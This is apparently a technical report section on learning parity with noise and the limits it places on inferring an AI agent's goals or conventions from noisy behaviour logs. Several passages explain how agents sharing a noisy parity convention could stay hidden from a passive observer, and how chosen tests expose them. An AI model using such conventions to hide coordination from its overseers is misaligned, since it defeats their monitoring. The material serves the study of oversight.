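Many learning programs tolerate random errors because they use individual records only to estimate averages. Michael Kearns formalized this approach as the statistical query model. A program in this model specifies a property of a request and its correct entry, such as "the request has a sign-off and the system approves it". It then receives the share of cases with that property, accurate to within some tolerance τ, without access to individual records.

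An observer can answer such a query from about 1/τ² records. If the judge flips entries at a known rate, the observer can correct the averages with the same kind of formula that recovers a true approval rate from a recorded one. A program that works with statistical queries therefore also works with a noisy log, though it needs moderately more records. According to Gollakota and Liang, the statistical query model covers most known algorithms for a wide range of common learning problems.

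Parity rules are an exception. Suppose the list consists of features 3, 8 and 11. The system approves half of all requests, half of those with feature 3, and half of those with both features 3 and 8. The approval rate differs from one half only in queries that involve all three features. In a weighted sum, a feature that adds points raises the approval rate by itself if it can affect the decision.

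The general reason is that any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all requests, so they are uncorrelated. An answer that would point to one list gives the program almost no information about the others. Blum and his co-authors quote an earlier theorem that quantifies this. If a set of possible rules contains d rules that are nearly uncorrelated, any program that does noticeably better than guessing needs either at least d^(1/3)/2 queries or a tolerance no larger than 2/d^(1/3). For parity rules over n features, d = 2ⁿ. With 100 features, the program needs about 5 billion queries or a tolerance of about one in 5 billion. With 1,000 features, it needs about 10¹⁰⁰ queries or a tolerance of about one in 10¹⁰⁰.

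The theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. But it also applies to accurate logs, from which elimination easily finds the list. Elimination is not subject to the limit because it adds particular records together, which a program given only averages cannot do. The theorem therefore explains why the usual ways of tolerating noise fail for parities, but it does not prove that LPN is hard.

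The block algorithm shows that a program can solve some problems efficiently from noisy records but not from statistical queries. Suppose the observer knows that the hidden list lies within a particular set of about log n × log log n features. There are still too many possible lists for statistical queries, but the block algorithm finds the right one in polynomial time despite the noise. This was the first known example of such a problem. Blum and his co-authors also proved that if a program can learn a set of rules from queries about groups of O(log n) records, another program can do at least noticeably better than guessing with queries about single records.

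### Short lists and sparse requests

If the hidden list is short, the observer can try every list of that length. The approval log's original example was a list of three features, and with 50 features there are only 19,600 such lists. A program could compare all of them with the log almost instantly. With 1,000 features and a billion lists per second, the times are:

| Length of the list | Possible lists | Time |
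|---|---|---|
| 3 | 166 million | 0.2 seconds |
| 5 | 8 trillion | 2 hours |
| 10 | 3 × 10²³ | 8 million years |

For any fixed length k, the number of lists grows like n^k, so the search takes polynomial time. But if k grows with n, the exponent grows too. Gregory Valiant's algorithm uses fast matrix multiplication to reduce the exponent from k to about 0.8k at any fixed noise rate.

When the noise rate is low, Chen and colleagues do better by combining a guess about the features with a guess about the records. Their program picks k/η features at random, ignores the rest, and applies elimination to k/η random records. This works if the chosen features include the whole list and the chosen records are all correct. The first condition holds with probability about (k/(ηn))^k and the second with probability about e^(−k), so the running time is on the order of (ηn/k)^k, apart from smaller factors.

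To find a list of 10 features out of 1,000 at a noise rate of 2 percent, the program would pick 500 features and 500 records at a time. The search would take about four months, compared with 65 years for guessing 1,000 correct records and 8 million years for trying every list.

The problem also changes if the list is long but each request has only a few features. Researchers call this version noisy k-XOR, where k is the number of features in each request. If k = 5 and n = 1,000, there are about 8 trillion possible requests, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so a long log contains many requests that overlap heavily. Mao describes an algorithm that uses these overlaps to recover the list in polynomial time from about n^(k/2)/(1 − 2η)² records, for any fixed k of at least 3. (If k is even, the list and its complement always give the same answers, so no method can tell them apart.)

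Noise increases the number of records that efficient methods need here by far more than a constant factor. Without errors, elimination needs roughly n ln n/k records, enough for every feature to appear, which is about 1,400 for k = 5 and n = 1,000. With errors, Mao's method needs on the order of n^2.5 records for the same k and n, or about 30 million, even though a number proportional to n would contain enough information.

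Efficient methods may not need so many records. Mao proves that a broad family of tests, those based on low-degree polynomials, can't detect a hidden rule from substantially fewer. This limit is often a good predictor of which statistical problems are hard, but methods based on elimination already beat it when the noise rate falls as n grows. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) improves one of these methods and lists finding a reliable way to predict the hard cases as an open problem.

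### The evidence that LPN is hard

As of December 2026, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for LPN at a fixed noise rate or proved that none exists. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (September 2026) still lists the question as open. Proving that no such algorithm exists would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a program could find the list that contradicts the fewest entries in polynomial time.

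The main evidence that LPN is hard is that researchers have worked on it since the early 1990s with little success. They have had good reason to try, because a fast algorithm would break the authentication and encryption schemes that cryptographers have built on LPN. A related problem, in which an adversary chooses both the requests and the errors, is NP-hard if the share of errors is large enough. But that does not show that the problem is hard for random logs, since the hard cases could be rare.

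Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, rule out one way this could happen. They prove that a program that solves even a small share of random logs can be turned into one that solves almost all smaller, less noisy logs. Their proof combines k small logs into a large one by placing the features side by side and adding the entries. The combined log has a noise rate of (1 − (1 − 2η)^k)/2, the same growth in noise that makes elimination fail. So if LPN is hard for a typical small log, it is hard for almost all of the corresponding large logs.

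Stronger evidence would be a proof that random logs are as hard to solve as the most difficult ones. Such a proof starts with an arbitrary set of requests and adds random groups of them together, so that the sums look like random requests. In earlier proofs, the sums had to be almost perfectly random, which required groups of about n/log n requests. Adding that many entries pushes the noise rate close to one half, so these proofs don't apply to logs with a low noise rate. They also start from a problem with an error rate of about (log n)²/n, only slightly above the rates at which programs can solve it in polynomial time.

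Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, found a way to use smaller groups. The sums no longer have to be random, as long as no efficient program can tell them from random requests. Suppose someone has a fast program for LPN. For any set of requests, there are two possibilities:

- If the sums pass for random requests, the LPN program works on them and recovers the hidden list.
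- If they do not, some efficient program can tell them from random requests, which solves a second problem that researchers also believe to be hard.

A fast LPN program would therefore solve at least one of the two problems for every set of requests. If no pair of efficient programs can do that, LPN is hard at noise rates of n^(−α), for any constant α between 0 and 1. LPN is then also hard at a fixed rate such as η = 0.1. An observer with a less noisy log could flip extra entries at random to raise its noise rate to 0.1, so a program that solved LPN at 0.1 would solve the less noisy problem too.

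The new result strengthens the case for hardness but does not prove it. The paper calls its assumption about the two problems non-standard and says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has studied it independently. The best known algorithms for both problems take more than polynomial time, which is the same kind of evidence that already existed for LPN.

Recent events give reason to be cautious about such evidence. Many results in computer science relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least like 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis, Anthropic in *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

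That discovery does not give a fast algorithm for LPN. Blum and his co-authors had already found an LPN algorithm with an exponent slightly smaller than n. Such an improvement may also matter little in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. LPN will remain an example of noise making a feasible computation infeasible unless someone finds a polynomial-time algorithm for it, or at least one that is fast at realistic sizes.

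### Learning with errors and the lattice results

Learning with errors, the problem behind the hardness result for weighted sums with Massart noise, is closely related to LPN. Its arithmetic uses remainders after division by a larger number q, and a typical error changes an answer by only a small amount. LPN has only two possible answers, so every error changes an answer to the opposite one.

Researchers have proved that a method for solving random cases of learning with errors would also solve the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. No proof of comparable strength exists for LPN, so there is less theoretical support for its hardness.

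In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than exponential time. The algorithm applies to structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make encryption more efficient. The most practical attacks ignore these patterns, while the new one uses them (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). It matters only for structures far larger than those in current encryption standards.

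Unstructured lattices have no such patterns. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better attack on the main unstructured systems, with or without a quantum computer, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of those systems. The equations in an approval log with random requests have no algebraic pattern either, so the new attack gives no direct reason to doubt that LPN is hard. But the findings that support unstructured lattices don't also support LPN, because nobody has shown that LPN is as hard as those lattice problems.

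The hardness result for Massart noise, which uses learning with errors without algebraic structure, also still holds. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for some unstructured cases that runs in time about 2^(n/ln ln n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. This is faster than exponential time but, for large n, still too slow to contradict the assumption behind the hardness result.

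## Whether the parity result applies to agents and their conventions

LPN is a problem about hidden lists of features, whereas an observer of an AI system wants to know about goals and conventions. A short argument connects the two using only standard steps, though it is an illustration and not a published theorem.

### Turning a parity problem into a goal

Suppose the approval system earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and the correct decision is to approve when an odd number of features from a hidden list are present. The observer knows everything about this reward function except the list. If the log is accurate, the observer can find the list quickly with Gaussian elimination.

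Now suppose someone has a fast program that infers such rewards from noisy logs. They could use it to solve any LPN problem:

1. Write each LPN example as a log entry, with its features as the request and its answer as the recorded decision. The result has the same statistics as the log of an approval system with that hidden list and a judge with error rate η.
2. Run the program on this log to get a reward function.
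3. Pick a random request and work out which decision the reward function favors. Change feature 1 in the request and work it out again. If the favored decision changes, feature 1 is probably on the list.
4. Repeat this with other random requests and take the majority result. Then do the same for every other feature.

The last two steps are needed because the program might return the reward function in an unfamiliar form, such as a neural network. The form doesn't matter as long as the decision the function favors is easy to compute and usually right. If that decision is right for 90 percent of requests, each comparison is right at least 80 percent of the time, and about 40 comparisons are enough to determine whether each feature is on the list. Predicting the decisions reliably is therefore as hard as finding the list for a parity goal.

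A fast program for inferring these rewards would also be a fast program for LPN. Researchers still build on the assumption that no such program exists; *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), for example, derives a hardness theorem from it. If this assumption is right, noise makes an otherwise feasible inference infeasible, even for an observer who knows the form of the reward and the judge's error rate. But the argument applies only to methods that must work for parity goals. Fast methods exist for weighted sums with the same kind of random error.

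### Random choices instead of recording errors

The errors can also come from the agent. If the approval system is Boltzmann-rational and gains 1 from a correct decision, it makes the wrong one with probability 1/(1 + exp(β)). For β = ln 9, or about 2.2, this probability is 0.1. Every request has the same stakes, so the system errs equally often on all of them. An accurate log of its decisions then has the same statistics as the log of a perfectly consistent system whose judge flips one entry in ten, so finding the list is again an LPN problem.

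With weighted goals, this kind of randomness helped the observer. It adds information here too, because the rate of wrong decisions shows how much the system gains from a correct one. But wrong decisions also make the list so hard to find, and the observer needs the list to tell which decisions are wrong.

The difficulty depends heavily on β. This table shows the average time needed to find a list among 1,000 features by guessing which records are correct, at a billion steps per second:

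| β | Wrong decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 10% | More than 10³⁸ years |
| 4.4 | 1.2% | 9 days |
| 5 | 0.7% | 50 minutes |
| 6.6 | 0.14% | 14 seconds |

If the system is a language model whose sampling temperature controls β, halving the temperature reduces the time from 10³⁸ years to nine days.

An observer who cannot change the temperature may be able to use differences in stakes. Suppose the system gains 3 instead of 1 from deciding certain requests correctly, and the observer can recognize those requests. At β = 2.2, the system gets one in 730 of them wrong. The observer can discard the rest of the log and find the list in under a minute from a few thousand high-stakes records. So random choices are equivalent to LPN only if the stakes are about equal everywhere or the observer can't tell where they are high.

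### Behavior that unfolds over time

Agents usually act over many steps, and several established results cover noisy parities in sequential behavior. None is directly about inferring rewards, but they show how little an agent needs to behave like a noisy parity.

A hidden Markov model moves randomly between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning Nonsingular Phylogenies and Hidden Markov Models*, adapt a 1994 construction by Michael Kearns and others to show that four hidden states are enough to produce noisy parities. If the approval log recorded each request one feature at a time, followed by the decision, the hidden state would need to hold only the current feature and whether the number of listed features so far is odd or even. The last symbol would be this parity, sometimes flipped. If LPN is hard, no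 fast program can learn every model of this kind from its output, so an agent with a tiny memory can be infeasible to learn.

Most small models are easier to learn than the parity model. Mossel and Roch also give a polynomial-time algorithm for hidden Markov models in which the table of transition probabilities at each step has a determinant that is not too close to zero. Roughly, every difference between hidden states must leave some trace in the next state. The parity model fails this condition because its next state depends on the running parity but not on the feature just read. The algorithm also uses the joint statistics of three observations at a time as one of its main inputs, but in the parity model any record that omits one of the listed features looks like a series of coin tosses. Mossel and Roch warn that many practical models fail the determinant condition too, because the number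 of possible states differs from step to step.

An agent that already knows the rule does not have this difficulty. *Algorithmic Polarization for Hidden Markov Models* (Guruswami, Nakkiran and Sudan, 2018) studies how to compress the output of a hidden Markov model, which requires exploiting regularities in that output. It gives a fast method for models known in advance and shows that doing equally well with unknown models would solve LPN. Similarly, two agents that share a parity convention can use it with almost no computation, while an outsider may be unable to find it.

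Language models' outputs have a regular structure, but it doesn't guarantee that an observer can learn a model's behavior from samples. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built large tables with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations, filled with numbers derived from the model's probabilities. In a wide range of models, each row was approximately a combination of a few patterns. The researchers could even generate a reasonable response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated, nonsensical prompts. But they also show that a simple type of model with exactly this structure can produce noisy parities, and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) notes that two patterns are enough.

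Noisy parities can also defeat a learner that only needs to respond well to another agent. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) constructs a game in which an opponent's moves encode a random set of features, and its last move gives the noisy parity of the features on a hidden list. The learner chooses which of the opponent's moves to count, and wins if the parity of its count matches the last move. With η = 0.1, counting exactly the listed features wins 90 percent of the time and any other choice wins only half the time, so learning to play well requires finding the list. Bai and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time method for learning the best response to every fixed opponent would solve LPN.

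This game is hard because of noise, since elimination would find the list if the last move were always right. The opponent must also have a memory. If each of the opponent's moves depends only on the current situation, learning the best response is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, for which efficient algorithms exist. The theorem does not cover what the opponent wants, and a learner could respond perfectly without knowing.

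### When errors are related

LPN assumes independent errors, but an agent's errors at neighboring steps, or a judge's errors in the same transcript, may be related. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) proves that LPN stays hard under a weak form of dependence. In this version, the records come in small groups, and the chance of each error may depend on earlier errors in its group but must stay within δ of one half. For groups of three and δ = 0.01, the paper's bound implies that the problem is at least as hard as ordinary LPN with an 18 percent error rate.

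That covers only records that are almost pure noise, with error rates between 49 and 51 percent in this example. It doesn't cover related errors at an overall rate of 10 percent. Golowich and colleagues needed the lemma to show that exploring an unknown environment can take more computation than making predictions about it, which is a different task from inferring a reward.

Strong dependence between errors can make the problem easy. Suppose the judge works in sessions and swaps the two labels in one session out of ten, so that every entry in that session is wrong and one entry in ten is still wrong overall. If the observer adds two records from the same session, the errors cancel, because either both entries are wrong or neither is. The sums are error-free equations, which the observer can solve for the list by elimination. An observer who knows how errors are grouped may therefore be able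 to avoid LPN.

### Learning a group's convention

An agent joining a group has to learn its conventions, such as which side of the road to use. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, treat a convention as one of several equilibria, which are patterns of behavior where no agent gains by deviating alone. They train simulated agents by having them play with one another, and add a reward for matching a few observed actions from the real group to the training objective. The observations steer the agents to the equilibrium the group uses, rather than another one they could reach through play.

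In one experiment, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal reached and losing 5 for each collision. Training from scratch produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. A new agent trained with self-play needed only twenty observed actions, two from each driver, to learn the group's convention. Imitating the same twenty actions without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

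In another experiment, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, which allows at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages. Imitation alone was enough to train the speaker, which needs to learn only three symbols, but not the listener, which also has to learn how to move. Adding self-play made it possible to train the listener with relatively few observations.

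In a third game, two agents could collect plants for a small, guaranteed reward or hunt a stag together for a larger one. Self-play alone did not lead to joint hunting in any of the 40 runs, but self-play with a moderate number of observations of hunters often did. Observations can therefore lead agents to conventions that they would not otherwise learn in training.

The records in these experiments were accurate, but noise would do little harm to conventions like these. Even if one record in ten shows the wrong side of the road, about five records are enough to identify the correct side. Noise would also do little harm to the language, because the observer can learn the symbol for each landmark separately. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) considers agents that cannot see each other's choices directly. Two agents try to meet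 on the left or on the right, and each ends up on the wrong side 10 percent of the time. Even when both aim for the same side, they meet only 82 percent of the time. The paper mainly studies how such failures affect how quickly agents settle on a convention, and it proposes using the likelihood of past outcomes to rule out alternatives.

Some conventions are hard to learn even without noise. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies groups whose members start each encounter with a handshake of k moves. The agents learn each other's preferences from the handshake and then cooperate accordingly. If a newcomer gets the handshake wrong, its partner switches to a cautious strategy, which may be the worst outcome for a newcomer trying to cooperate.

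The newcomer can watch other members before joining. With N possible moves, there are N^(2k) possible joint histories of the handshake, and in the worst case they follow no pattern, so the newcomer can only guess in a case it has not seen. If it has seen M different histories, the probability that it fails is

(1 − 1/N^k) × (1 − M/N^(2k)).

With two moves and ten steps, there are about a million histories. A newcomer that has seen half of them fails about half the time. To fail less than 5 percent of the time, it must have seen about 95 percent of them.

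Loftin and colleagues also show that a newcomer need not imitate the group for the whole encounter. It can imitate a member until cooperation begins, then commit to a fixed strategy under which a partner who responds sensibly does about as well as before. This works if the group's members cooperate successfully within that first phase and adapt well to any partner. The required number of observations then grows exponentially with the length of the first phase instead of the whole encounter. With two possible moves, ten steps of imitation and an encounter of 100 steps, the main factor in the bound falls from about 10⁶¹ to 4 million.

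Both bounds count the observations a newcomer needs when it sees every move accurately and is told the preferences of the agents it watches, so neither shows that noise makes conventions qualitatively harder to learn. A handshake without a pattern takes exponentially many records because the newcomer has to learn each case separately. A parity convention takes few records because each one gives information about the whole rule, but once the records contain errors, the newcomer can't extract that information efficiently.

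| Convention | Accurate records | One record in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on the left or right | 1 record | About 5 records |
| One symbol for each of three landmarks | 1 record per landmark | About 5 per landmark |
| Ten-step handshake with two moves and no pattern | About a million different histories | Even more |
| Parity of a hidden list from 1,000 features | About 1,010 records and one second of computing | About 1,900 records in principle, but infeasible to compute |

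Self-play would not help an observer find the parity convention. If two agents only need to give the same answer, every list works equally well, so playing together can lead them to any of about 10³⁰¹ lists. The observer would have to identify the right one from the agents' answers, and a nearly right list fits those answers no better than a random list. The observer knows the agents' goal, which is to match, but not the convention they use.

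### Whether real goals resemble parities

One objection is that realistic goals don't depend on whether a count is odd or even. Most goals are about outcomes, and a feature that improves an outcome in one case usually does so in similar cases. Under a parity rule, changing any listed feature always reverses the decision. A hardness result that depends on such rules may have little bearing on the goals that AI systems actually have.

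Experience with machine learning supports this objection. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi point out that even prediction is intractable in theory for many useful kinds of model, including neural networks, yet training them often works well in practice. Real data must have some helpful structure that the theory leaves out, although researchers find it hard to say exactly what it is. The behavior of real agents could be easier to learn than the worst cases for the same reason.

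But a general preference for simple goals would not exclude parities. Listing which of 1,000 features are in a parity takes 1,000 bits, and a weighted sum with a separate weight for every feature usually takes more. An agent also needs very little memory to follow a parity rule. To exclude parities, the observer has to assume that single features or small groups of features affect the agent's decisions on their own. This assumption about the agent is often reasonable, but it doesn't follow from a preference for simplicity.

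A better argument is that AI systems acquire their goals through training, and a network is unlikely to learn a parity over hundreds of features from rewards or examples alone. Ordinary training adjusts a network using averages over many examples, and such methods struggle with large parities even when every example is accurate. In *Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks*, Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) trained small neural networks on an unlimited supply of noisy parity examples. With an error rate of 40 percent, a network learned a parity over 20 features in 39 seconds and one over 30 features in 139 seconds. At the highest error rates, no run with 30 features succeeded within three hours.

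Smaller parity problems are less of an obstacle for the observer. Jiang and colleagues combined their networks with older methods and estimated that a problem with 125 features and a 25 percent error rate would take about three and a half hours, starting from 12 billion records. They also cite a team that solved a problem with 150 features at the same error rate in less than five hours on 80 processor cores. An observer with enough records and computing power could therefore recover the hidden list from an approval log with 50 features, even if the list were long.

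An agent can be given a rule instead of learning it in training. A language model that can run programs can compute a checksum over a thousand features, even if its network never learned to, as long as its developers or another agent supply the list of features. This matters more for conventions than for goals, because a convention can be arbitrary if the agents share it.

In 2001, the computer scientists Nicholas Hopper and Manuel Blum proposed a convention of this kind, a login method in which a user and a computer share a secret list of features. The computer sends random sets of features, and the user reports whether each set contains an odd or even number of features from the list, but deliberately answers wrong some of the time. If the user answers wrong one time in ten, the computer receives about 90 correct answers in 100, while an impostor who guesses gets about 50 right. An eavesdropper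 could find the list by elimination if every answer were correct, but the deliberate errors, which are a form of decision noise, protect the list by forcing the eavesdropper to solve LPN.

Han, Jiang and Wu (2024) show in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* that predicting behavior can be much easier than finding the rule behind it. For example, a process that almost never changes its state is easy to predict, although an observer sees too few changes to estimate how often they happen. For hidden Markov models with a fixed number of states and symbols, Han and colleagues give a polynomial-time method whose prediction error shrinks at the best possible rate, even when the data do not determine the model's parameters. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do nearly as well when the number of states grows with the length of the record. Noisy parities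 belong to this harder case, because a model with fixed transition probabilities needs extra states to track its position in the request.

A low average error can also be misleading. Suppose that before each decision, the log records 100 random features, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. A program that treats the decision as a coin toss too will still do as well as possible on 100 of every 101 symbols, so its average error will be very close to the minimum even though it has learned nothing about the agent.

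Nobody has noticed large parities in the behavior of AI systems, but this is weak evidence that there are none. According to Jiang and colleagues, distinguishing a noisy parity from pure coin tosses is as hard as finding the hidden list of features. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) proves that even estimating how many features matter is as hard as learning the rule. If two agents used such a convention with occasional errors, an observer who had only passive records of their answers to random requests would probably conclude that the answers were random.

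## What chosen tests recover that passive records do not

Two agents that share a parity convention can hide it from an observer who has to wait for requests to arrive, but not from one who can send requests. The approval system declines a request with no features and approves a request with a single feature only if that feature is on the hidden list. If there are no errors, an observer can send 100 requests, each with a different single feature, and learn the hidden list from the answers.

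### Repeating a test

Now suppose that each log entry is wrong with probability 0.1 and that the error is fresh each time, so the same request may be logged correctly on one occasion and wrongly on the next. The observer can repeat each test m times, for an odd number m, and take the majority. The majority is wrong with probability

Σ C(m, k) η^k (1 − η)^(m−k), summed over all k greater than m/2,

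where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries out of m. To be right about all 100 features with 99 percent confidence, the observer can afford an error of about one in 10,000 per feature.

| Repetitions per feature | Chance of a wrong majority | Chance that all 100 features are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 42% |
| 9 | 0.089% | 91% |
| 11 | 0.030% | 97% |
| 13 | 0.0099% | 99% |

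For 100 features, 13 repetitions of each test are enough, or 1,300 tests in all. For 1,000 features, the same confidence takes 19 repetitions of each test, or 19,000 in all, whereas guessing which passive records are correct would take more than 10³⁸ years.

The number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The observer can avoid even this small increase by using an error-correcting code, the technique that lets disks recover damaged data, to choose requests with many features. The answers then form a noisy copy of a codeword, which a program can decode quickly, and the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of features. By this report's standard, noise no longer makes the inference qualitatively harder.

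Repetition also works if the system itself errs at random, provided the observer can restart it.

### When the same test always gives the same error

When a language model and the judge reading its output both always pick their most likely answer, they may repeat their mistakes exactly. If one request in ten always gets the same wrong answer, about ten of the 100 single-feature tests will be wrong, however often the observer repeats them.

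The observer can instead compare the answers to related requests, as in the argument that inferring parity goals is as hard as LPN. For each feature, the observer takes a random request, changes that feature, and checks whether the answer changes. Each of the two requests is random on its own, so the comparison misleads at most 20 percent of the time. If the observer repeats this with new random requests and takes a majority vote, 31 comparisons per feature are enough for 100 features and 99 percent confidence. The same 31 starting requests can be used for every feature, so the total is 31 + 3,100 = 3,131 tests.

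In *Lecture 16*, notes from an MIT course, Rubinfeld and Hasenplaugh (2012) show that this method tolerates errors on almost a quarter of all requests, even if an adversary chooses which ones. Only one list can differ from the answers on less than a quarter of requests, because any two lists disagree with each other on half of them.

Random errors are easier to handle. With them, a comparison is correct with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)²/2, which is above one half for any η below one half. At η = 0.4, the probability is 52 percent, and the observer needs about 8,600 comparisons per feature.

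### Frequent errors in the worst places

If an adversary can place errors on more than a quarter of requests, comparing pairs that differ in one feature may fail. Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, solved this problem for a cryptographic purpose. They wanted to show that if a function is hard to invert, certain parities of its hidden input are hard to guess, so they needed a way to turn a slightly successful guesser into the input itself. Their method builds the list one feature at a time:

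1. Start with two partial lists, one that includes feature 1 and one that leaves it out.
2. To score a partial list that covers the first k features, send pairs of requests that have the same later features but independently drawn first k features. The later features affect both correct answers equally and cancel, so the partial list alone predicts whether the two answers should match. The score is the share of pairs it predicts correctly minus the share it gets wrong.
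3. Discard partial lists that score close to zero. Extend each survivor in two ways, with and without the next feature, and return to step 2 until the lists cover every feature.

The search stays small because the scores at each stage add up to 1. If the true list matches 60 percent of the answers and misses 40 percent, each of its partial versions scores at least (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04, and at most 25 of the 2^k partial lists at stage k can score that high. With 100 features, roughly 45 million tests give 99 percent confidence that the true list survives. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features.

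The result may be several candidate lists. In general, at most 1/(4ε²) lists can match a share 1/2 + ε of the answers. If the errors fell at random, checking the candidates against fresh requests would identify the correct one, but if an adversary placed the errors, several lists may fit equally well, and no further test can separate them.

When several candidates fit equally well, it may also be that the system doesn't follow a parity rule at all. Suppose it approves a request when at least two of features 1, 2 and 3 are present. The lists "feature 1", "feature 2" and "feature 3" each match only 75 percent of its answers. In 1993, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour showed how to combine such candidates into other rules, including small decision trees. Here, giving equal weight to the three single-feature lists and to the opposite of the parity of all three reproduces the system's rule exactly.

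### Choosing how a sequence begins

When behavior unfolds over many steps, the observer can choose the first part of a sequence, rather than a single request, and see how the system continues it. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, study how this helps in learning hidden Markov models, which are hard to learn from passive samples because they can encode noisy parities. They note that single-feature tests already solve the parity case, and look for a method that does not depend on the rule being a parity.

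Their methods rely on the low rank of a table that has a row for every possible beginning of a sequence and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation given that beginning. The rank is the number of rows needed to build all the others as weighted sums, and it never exceeds the number of hidden states. In the parity model, only the running parity affects what follows, so at any point two beginnings, one odd and one even, can represent all the others. A learner finds a few such beginnings at each point and works out how to write the row for each one, extended by one symbol, as a weighted sum of the rows for the next set.

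| Result | The observer supplies | The observer receives | What can be learned in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and colleagues, exact version | A beginning and a continuation | The exact probability of that continuation, plus ordinary samples | Any low-rank model |
| Kakade and colleagues, sampled version | A beginning | One random continuation | Low-rank models with high "fidelity" |
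| Liu and Moitra | A beginning | One random continuation | Any low-rank model |

Fidelity roughly measures how clearly differences between beginnings show up in the continuations. For a parity with noise rate η, fidelity is at least (1 − 2η)²/2, or 0.32 at η = 0.1, so the standard hard case becomes easy. Other hidden Markov models have exponentially low fidelity, and Kakade and colleagues left open whether a learner could handle them.

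Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that a program can approximate any low-rank language model by querying it. Small errors in the program's estimates would otherwise multiply with every symbol and could grow exponentially over a long sequence, so the program corrects its estimate after each symbol by solving an optimization problem that keeps the errors from compounding. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the number of symbols, the length of the sequence and the inverse of the permitted error.

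These theorems assume that the observer can supply any beginning, including words or actions the system would never have produced, and that the system will continue as if the beginning were genuine. Some interfaces to language models do not allow this, because they let a user write only one side of a conversation. The theorems also require exactly low rank, while real language models have only approximately low rank. The observer gets only a copy of the system's behavior, so all the ambiguity in inferring reward from behavior remains.

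### The same data with and without queries

*Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* compares passive samples with queries on the same task and at the same required accuracy. In its simplest case, a hidden set contains the bit strings that satisfy certain parity equations. For the approval system, this could be the set of all requests paired with their correct decisions. The observer can access a corrupted version of the set, with some strings missing and others wrongly added. The corruption is fixed, so asking twice about the same string gives the same answer.

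The learner needs only a rough description of the hidden set, meaning a regular set that is no larger and that covers the hidden set with a few shifted copies. A single parity rule has a trivial description of this kind, so the hardness proof encodes several copies of an LPN problem in one set. Even a rough description of that set then yields a short list of candidates for the secret.

If the learner sees only random members of the corrupted set, polynomially many are enough in principle to find the description, but no polynomial-time program can do so unless LPN is easy at a certain fixed noise rate. This is true even when only one hidden set is compatible with the data, so the difficulty is purely computational. If the learner can also test whether any chosen string belongs to the corrupted set, a polynomial-time program can find the description. It again tests related inputs, for example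 by adding three members of the set together and checking whether the sum is also a member.

Queries also have a limit here. Let η now be the number of missing and added strings as a share of the hidden set's size. Below η = 1/3, a program with queries can recover the hidden set exactly in time polynomial in n and 1/(1 − 3η). At exactly 1/3, the answer is still unique, but if the learner does not know the set's size, finding it can take on the order of 2ⁿ samples and queries, because two corrupted sets that differ in a single string can have different answers. The rough description is still easy to find. Above 1/3, two hidden sets can fit the same data, and the learner cannot tell them apart even with unlimited samples and queries.

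### Choosing the environment

Chosen tests can also reduce the ambiguity that would exist even without noise. The approval log did not show whether a verified identity counts for more than a manager's sign-off, but the observer could offer the system one request of each kind and let it approve only one. The hospital could present its medical AI with a test patient who takes the second drug.

Amin and Singh turn this into a general procedure for an observer who can design any environment on a fixed set of situations:

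1. Pair up the situations. In each pair, let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other situation. Its choice reveals which of the two it prefers. One environment can test every pair at once, and repeated rounds among the winners find the best situation. A similar tournament finds the worst.
2. For every other situation, let the agent either stay there forever or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the worst situation with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
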